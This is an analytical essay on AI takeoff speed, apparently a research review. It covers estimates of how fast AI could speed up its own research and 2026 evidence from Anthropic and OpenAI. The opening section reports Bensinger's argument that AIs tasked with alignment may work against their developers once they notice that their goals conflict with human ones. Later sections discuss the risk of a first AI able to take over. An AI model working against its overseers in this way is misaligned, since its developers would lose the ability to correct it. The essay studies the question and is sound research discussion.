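Bensinger expects the plan to have AIs solve alignment to fail even if progress is smooth. He thinks the AIs will work against their developers, make confident mistakes, or visibly make no progress. He also thinks an AI clever enough to do the work is probably clever enough to notice that its own goals conflict with human ones. He compares a slower takeoff to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold, which improves their chances only slightly.

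MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all this work will be insufficient, even with help from AIs of about human level and any extra time people manage to gain. Another commenter responded by asking why anyone should be confident that it will be enough. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question. Showing that the work might fail is enough to support the claim that the risk is intolerable, but not the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

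The comparison with alchemy doesn't help much here. People now understand that no chemical process can turn lead into gold, so more years of chemistry wouldn't have worked. MacAskill and Bensinger disagree about whether alignment is like this. Kraus takes a middle position. He accepts that AI might become useful for alignment research only when it is already dangerous, but he finds it hard to rule out an earlier AI that produces real insights and can be trusted not to kill anyone.

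### What survives slow progress

A modest version of the argument holds whatever the speed of takeoff, because it requires no intelligence explosion or jump in capability. At some point people will probably face an AI that could take over, and they will have tested their alignment methods only on AIs that couldn't. If the methods fail then, people may not get a second attempt. The argument is somewhat weaker if the boundary between the two kinds of AI is blurred, because people might survive a few early failures, but they can't count on that. It supports treating the first AI that could take over as a serious extinction risk, but it doesn't imply that the methods will fail.

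The stronger claim, that everyone will die, requires further premises. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely favourable review, points out that the book moves between two versions of its title. One says that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and the other leaves out the condition about techniques. Getting from the first to the second requires assuming, for example, that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like the present one. A fast takeoff from today's AI would make that assumption plausible. A slow one makes it doubtful, since both the techniques and the world would have changed after dozens of rounds of correction.

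Without a fast takeoff, near-certain extinction depends on premise 4, that correcting weaker systems won't remove the faults that matter. Harms imagines Yudkowsky arguing that even with a decade of smooth progress, people would fail because the problem is too hard for them. The evidence in these exchanges doesn't settle whether he is right. The Portuguese requests show that a repair can fail in circumstances its designers didn't test. Collier points to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile to users in 2023, and says developers have since made such behavior very rare. Both cases involve AIs far too weak to take over.

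## What determines how fast AI research could speed itself up?

Premise 2 is that superintelligence will follow automated AI research within months or sooner. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought the speed would depend on whether each improvement in an AI adds more research ability than the next improvement requires, but neither measured this. Economists already had models of how much research it takes to keep computer chips or crop yields improving, and they have since adapted those models to AI that does its own research.

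### A loop that depends on one number

Suppose AI can do every part of AI research as well as people can, and a company has a fixed stock of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, each copy of the AI needs half as much computing power, so the company can run twice as many copies. The larger workforce then finds better software, which lets the company run even more copies.

Diminishing returns work against this speedup. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and they can make each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and balancing a model's size with the amount of data it learns from.

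A single number, r, captures the balance between the two forces. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research behind it doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a number of this kind in 2025, when they asked in a report for the research group Forethought whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. The speed of the loop follows from r in four steps:

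1. For efficiency to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. For efficiency to double again, total research has to grow by the same factor again. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the first.
3. Meanwhile the number of AI researchers has doubled, so they do twice as much research per month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

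If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last and has twice the workforce to do it, so progress keeps a steady pace. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.41 times as much research as the last, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much, so progress slows down. With r below 1, machines that can design better machines don't produce the explosion that Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow.

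The next table supposes that the first doubling takes one month. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32 times the efficiency) | Ten doublings (1,024 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 53 months |

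If each round of correction takes three months, people could complete no rounds during the first five doublings at r = 2, one round at r = 1.2, and three at r = 0.7.

The assumption that the first doubling takes one month matters as much as r does. According to a common estimate, algorithms have been getting about three times more efficient each year, doubling every seven or eight months. A one-month doubling therefore assumes that automation has already made research more than seven times as fast. If automation didn't speed up research at first, the five doublings would take 21 months at r = 2 and about six years at r = 0.7. Premise 2 doesn't strictly require r to be above 1, because a large enough burst of progress at the start could satisfy it before progress slowed.

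### Efficiency and capability

Software that is 32 times as efficient gets the same result with a thirty-second of the compute. This doesn't make an AI 32 times as intelligent, but a company could use the gain to run 32 times as many copies of the AI it has, or to train a better one on the same chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough way to convert efficiency into capability. Across past models, the ECI score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. If doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute, five doublings would add about 22 points. That is somewhat more than the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026. Nobody knows how many points separate an automated researcher from a superintelligence, so a value for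 r doesn't by itself give the length of the takeoff.

The simple loop assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and if he is right, doubling the number of AI copies won't always double the research.

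### Estimates of r

One can estimate r from history by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research effort behind them grew. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. When effort grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort grew roughly threefold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

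There is much less agreement about algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, became three times as efficient each year. Parker Whitfill and colleagues put the figure for the whole training process at 3.5, while Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in 2026, put it at 10. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the answer depends on the size of the model. They estimated gains in pretraining of 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. Here is what each figure would imply if research effort tripled every year:

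| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

So the published figures are compatible with a feedback loop that slows down and with one that keeps accelerating. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. If effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, Ho's 2024 estimate of r would fall from 1 to about 0.7. Growth that fast is possible now, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

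Epoch AI has also tried to estimate the returns to research more directly. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude from a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho that the returns could be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields.

All these estimates come from years when people did the research and companies kept buying more chips. Applying them to a period when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips assumes that human and AI labour behave alike.

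### Compute for experiments

AI researchers usually have to test their ideas, and testing takes chips. If the number of researchers grows a millionfold while the number of chips stays the same, most researchers might be left waiting to use them. Or they might design better experiments, run smaller ones and skip those that would fail.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input sets a limit. Suppose that labour and compute start out equally important and a company gets a million times as much labour but no more compute:

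| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 250,000 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

In the last case, research would go only twice as fast as before, however many AIs joined in. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, software progress alone could lead to an explosion only if improvements became easier to find as software got better. But then a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, the need for compute to run experiments doesn't prevent an explosion, and the outcome again depends on r.

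Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies respond by shifting their budgets heavily toward compute, then compute and researchers are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found this in their first model, with an elasticity of 2.58.

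Their second model accounts for the fact that a company building bigger AI models needs more compute for each relevant experiment. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than pay, even with cheap chips. Companies still put a growing share of their money into experiments, as if they couldn't do without them, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

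The two models give opposite answers, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio affects the estimate only if the true ratio changed over the decade. If it did, the second result in particular could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

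Even good data from those years wouldn't show how research works when a company has a million times more researchers than its chips can keep busy, because no company has ever been in that position. AI researchers might also be better than people at predicting from a small experiment how a large model will behave. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were enough, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size experiment takes. A one-off gain of this kind wouldn't change whether an explosion is possible in the second model, but the shortage of compute would keep easing if AI kept getting better at these predictions.

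### Working in parallel, and waiting for training

A thousand researchers don't discover things a thousand times as fast as one, partly because they duplicate each other's work and partly because some steps have to come after others. Suppose that doubling the workforce makes research only 1.41 times as fast. At r = 2, each doubling also needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, so it takes just as long and progress no longer accelerates. Five doublings then take 5 months instead of 2.8. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

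Training is one of the steps that people can't easily split up. In the simple loop, every discovery improves the AI workforce immediately. Some discoveries do, such as a way to run the existing model on fewer chips. Others help only once the company has trained a new model with them. In the illustration with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes about a week, so if a new model takes a month to train, the company would make discoveries faster than it could use them.

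More efficient software also shortens training, because it reaches the same result with less compute. If efficiency rose 32-fold, a model that used to take 32 days to train would take one, but it would be no better than the old model. To get a more capable successor, the company has to use some of the gain for a bigger training run, which takes longer. Training time therefore limits the number of AI researchers less than it limits their ability. It also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, which gives people some chance to check each new model before it helps build the next.

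Training may need more chips as well as more time. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many new algorithms help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which a better algorithm is useless until there is enough compute to run it. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would then stop rising at some point, however much the algorithms improved. They also say this version may overstate the limit, because researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have looked for other kinds of algorithms.

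### Tasks that AI can't do

This section has so far assumed that AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI research instead consists of many tasks, and AI can do a growing share of them but never quite all. People do the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing one extremely well doesn't make up for neglecting another.

This adds a second condition for an explosion, which is that AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Much as before, efficiency also has to improve fast enough for the AI workforce to grow. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

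Suppose first that a company has unlimited AI labour, but AI can do only half of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half. With the degree of complementarity that Tadepalli assumes, research can become at most about 6 times as productive as with people alone. The limit rises steeply as AI becomes able to do the last few tasks, to about 370 times if it can do 90% of all tasks and about 130,000 times if it can do 99%.

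Suppose that AI can do 99% of the tasks, but the company's chips supply only nine times as much labour as its human staff. Total labour is then ten times what it was, so research can't speed up more than tenfold. Automating more tasks would only divide the same chips among more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated both conditions from recent progress. He measured capability by the length of tasks AI can complete, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. For each condition he calculated a return like r, which has to be above 1.

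| Condition | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over human tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency grows | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When he drew values at random from the ranges of uncertainty, 49% of cases had both returns above 1. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out compute for experiments and for training, and limits on either could stop an explosion, so the 49% shouldn't be read as the probability of one.

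Crossing the threshold also matters less at first than the word "explosion" suggests. If the first doubling takes one month, five doublings take 4.6 months with an r of 1.07 and 5 months with an r of exactly 1, so a developer might not notice the difference. The ends of the interval for efficiency differ much more. Five doublings take 2.6 months with an r of 2.52 and more than four years with an r of 0.45.

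### Has the loop become self-sustaining already?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop could already keep itself going, with people still doing much of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress in AI would keep speeding up without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. To find the condition, they follow an improvement once around the loop and multiply the effects along the way:

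1. If research effort grows by 1%, algorithms eventually become about 1% more efficient. This is r, which they take to be 1.
2. If algorithms become 1% more efficient, the ECI score rises by about 0.065 points.
3. A rise of 0.065 points then has to increase research effort by at least 1%, or the next trip around the loop will be weaker than the last.

A one-point gain in ECI therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

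Cunningham and colleagues think the real figure is lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 comes to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of around ninefold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and speeding up an engineer's tasks doesn't speed up the experiments. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet.

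But this is an average over more than a year, and they expect each point to be worth more than the last, so it could hide a recent jump past 15%. Their result therefore describes the past better than the near future, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

They describe a second way to estimate how a better AI would affect research, which would give a hint of what full automation might change. The estimate depends on the share of the research budget that goes into running AI researchers, which nobody outside the companies knows. By their numbers, the loop would have 1 to 2 times the strength it needs if AI researchers took the whole budget, and 0.5 to 1 times the strength it needs if experiments took half. So even after full automation, the loop's strength might depend on how much compute the experiments use.

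### How far the software could go

In the first table, the first doubling at r = 2 takes a month, but no number of doublings takes more than 3.4 months in total. If r stayed at 2, software would become infinitely efficient before the end of the fourth month. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point.

Some parts of the software have little room for improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, engineers can at most double its speed by using the chip more fully. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts more than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose that training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one to almost nothing. The total compute needed falls by nearly half, so training efficiency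 roughly doubles, but the spurt then ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

Training data could also limit the speedup. Some researchers argue that better data accounts for most of the apparent progress in algorithms. AI might help by building new training exercises, but filtering the same web pages again and again will eventually stop improving the data.

The limit on how efficient AI software as a whole could become is mostly guesswork. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates explosions that run until they reach such a limit. To set the range of possible limits, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and had others review the answers. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of the two described these estimates as "especially speculative".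 He agreed with a critic that the real uncertainty is far wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

The ceiling matters most when r is high. At r = 2, going from 32 to 1,024 times the efficiency takes only about two more weeks, so the ceiling almost entirely determines how powerful the AI becomes but has little effect on when. At r = 0.7, the same step takes more than three and a half years. People would have time for 14 rounds of correction, and the ceiling might never matter.

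### Loops outside the software

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, which run through better software, better chip design and greater chip production. The two chip loops are slower, but they mean that the stock of chips isn't fixed. Even if the software loop fizzled out on its own, AI could earn money to buy more chips, which would make it more capable and let it earn more. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening already within AI companies. So if r is low, takeoff could still happen, but we should expect it to be slower.

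A fast feedback loop in AI research could also leave AI no better at much of what people can do. AI systems that do research learn fastest where a computer can check the result, as in making a program faster or proving a theorem. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve quickly at software, games and mathematics but more slowly at messier work. Such a system would be too narrow to count as superintelligence, though it might discover a way of learning that quickly broadened its abilities.

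Even if AI speeds up only some kinds of research, that could still hurt efforts to correct AI systems. It is easy to check whether a new algorithm uses less compute, but hard to check whether an AI has the right goals. AI might therefore speed up the work that makes it more capable long before it speeds up the work of finding its faults.

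## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

The historical estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements from a period when their own AIs were doing a growing share of the work, and Anthropic let METR examine much of its internal data.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a combined time equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

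The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, which also draws on confidential evidence, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

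METR's estimate also depends on how it analyses the scores. It ranges from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while without speeding up progress at the frontier.

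Outsiders can't check most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, partly on the grounds that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

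Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

### Why the estimate kept rising

Anthropic's own figures, which it publishes in system cards (technical reports on new models), rose during the autumn. According to Zvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR then arrived at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed this last increase to including new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October.

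The figure of 1.5 was a lower bound, while 1.9 is an average over a year, raised by the newest models, so the difference doesn't mean that research sped up by a quarter within six weeks. Zvi says that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this sceptical reading, and they do make it harder to defend. Three models are limited evidence, although METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months.

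In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without people. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. The 26% figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but the other three quarters take as long as before, the company may finish its next model only a little sooner.

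METR said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. On the day METR's report came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

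### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Anthropic's models could be improving faster for reasons other than AI doing research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

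The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. The companies did have more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Companies can spend that money on researchers, data and chips for experiments, none of which counts as training compute, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute Imas and Garicano.

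Anthropic's employees credit AI with much larger productivity gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

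METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions. It added that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's own survey, summarised in *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work from early-2026 AI. METR doubts that the gain was even that large. The reported gain is far below 12-fold, although these workers had older tools and different jobs.

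Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs to do the same job.

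### From faster staff to faster progress

Suppose Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This is a much stronger claim than saying AI makes the staff 1.7 times as productive.

One reason is that staff spend part of each project waiting for experiments. A ten-week project might involve five weeks of human work and five weeks of waiting. If people work 1.7 times as fast, the project still takes almost eight weeks, so it goes only 1.26 times as fast. To make the whole project 1.7 times as fast, they would have to finish their five weeks of work in about six days, nearly six times as fast as before.

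Bigger training runs also contribute to progress, and METR found no acceleration in the growth of training compute. If that growth used to provide half of all progress, the other half must now go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

Diminishing returns also make a speed-up hard to maintain. Suppose research effort was already tripling each year, roughly as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and AI then adds a one-time doubling. Algorithms improve twice as fast at first, but in the simple model behind r, the pace falls to about 1.4 times the old one after six months and 1.2 times after a year. To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI has to keep making research more productive.

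For these reasons, METR thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, since it would probably require other inputs to grow remarkably fast. For the same reasons, the staff could be right that they work several times as fast even though the company is progressing only twice as fast.

### What OpenAI's agents do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running its agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably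 grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because researchers would spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents succeed without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely between kinds of work, as this table shows. Two of the table's figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data.

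| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

This unevenness limits how much the agents can speed up research. An agent that watches a training run all night saves a researcher some trouble, but someone still has to build the training environment and start the run. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise in success rates overstates how much the agents improved if researchers learned to delegate the kinds of work that agents do well, and understates it if they started to delegate harder work.

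OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. The pretraining researchers credited humans with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These few recollections suggest that AI had started to contribute to the research taste that SAR requires, but only in pretraining.

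In another survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The headcount answer implies that 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. The gain in research progress should be smaller than this gain in staff productivity. The 1.7-fold gain is also far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported, although the two groups answered different questions about different models.

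OpenAI's figures for overall capability show only a small acceleration. On its internal version of the ECI, the leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI gives for the period since late 2024. The two periods overlap, so Epoch's figure may already include some of the acceleration. On the other hand, OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original. The comparison is too rough to rule out a somewhat larger speed-up, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's progress has doubled, as Anthropic's seems to have.

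Between May and October, the working time of AI agents per OpenAI researcher grew 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each calendar day. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If research effort had grown at a similar rate, the effect should eventually appear in the capability index. It may not appear yet, because a discovery made in October can't improve a model that finished training in September.

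### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

Naam thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. His evidence is a comparison of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours at 80% success in early 2026. In internal company data, Naam found 80% horizons on real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

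People often use a model's ECI score to predict its time horizon, since a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. Naam calculates that these predictions are 33 times too long for real work at OpenAI (about nine hours instead of 16 minutes) and 41 times too long at Google (about six hours instead of nine minutes). He finds that the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long. About seven doublings could make up a 100-fold shortfall, but Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

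Part of this gap was predictable. METR measured its tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and it knew that an expert in the relevant field might finish up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this and says *AI 2027* also expected a difference. A tenfold correction would leave the predictions for OpenAI about three times too long, which is still a large error but a much smaller one.

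The 16-minute horizon also depends heavily on the 80% success threshold. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so with a 50% threshold, their horizon would be somewhere near two hours. Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. If agents often fail at certain kinds of tasks, even short ones, their average success rate may fall below 80% at a very short length, although they can do many longer tasks.

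An agent can save a lot of time without being reliable. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her three hours. The agent has a 46% chance of success, and she needs 20 minutes to check the result. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. On average she spends just under two hours instead of three, so she gets through such tasks about 1.5 times as fast. This works only if she can spot the failures. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents produce "AI slop", which needs close checking.

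Naam's figures are stronger evidence against the idea that AI is about to replace researchers than against METR's finding that it already helps them. METR was told that the acceleration at Anthropic comes mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone. Naam also had hardly any data from Anthropic, where the acceleration seems to be largest, which he blames on the company publishing less than OpenAI does.

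His criticism does apply to the 1.9 figure itself. METR concedes that the AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so progress on messier work may have been slower. But METR also saw evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### Will the speed-up compound?

It is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026 than in the two years before, and that AI contributed to the acceleration. How much it contributed is much less certain, and the evidence for a similar acceleration at other companies is weak. Even a precise figure for the average speedup over the past year wouldn't show whether the feedback loop will keep accelerating, because very different histories can have the same average.

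Each invented history in the next table has an average pace of 1.9 from October 2025 to October 2026, then continues as it was going in October 2026.

| Pace from October 2025 to October 2026 | Average pace over the next year | Old-pace progress during one three-month round of correction |
|---|---|---|
| One sudden jump, otherwise the old pace | 1.0 | 3 months |
| A steady 1.9 | 1.9 | 6 months |
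| A steady rise from 1.0 to 2.8 | 3.7 | 11 months |

If Zvi is right about the unreleased models, they are evidence against the single jump. To decide between the other two histories, we would need a reliable estimate of how the pace changed within the year, but METR's public range for even the average is 1.1 to 2.9.

METR saw no evidence that shortages of data, training compute, compute for experiments or new algorithmic ideas would significantly hold back further progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But it isn't confident, since its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Even if there is no bottleneck at today's pace, one could appear at five times the pace, when AI would be producing far more ideas to test on the same chips.

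The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimated would be a more direct test. It requires research effort to grow by 15% per ECI point, or to double about every five points. In Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If that were true of the company's research as a whole, and the newer model scored less than five points higher, the loop would already have passed the threshold. But the polls are the only evidence for the doubling, and METR considers them weak.

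METR had access to Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and compute, which could also help narrow the estimates of r. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version. Zvi notes that a naive extrapolation from the public figures puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but the extrapolation assumes that the pace will keep rising, and the public figures can't establish that.

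## When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

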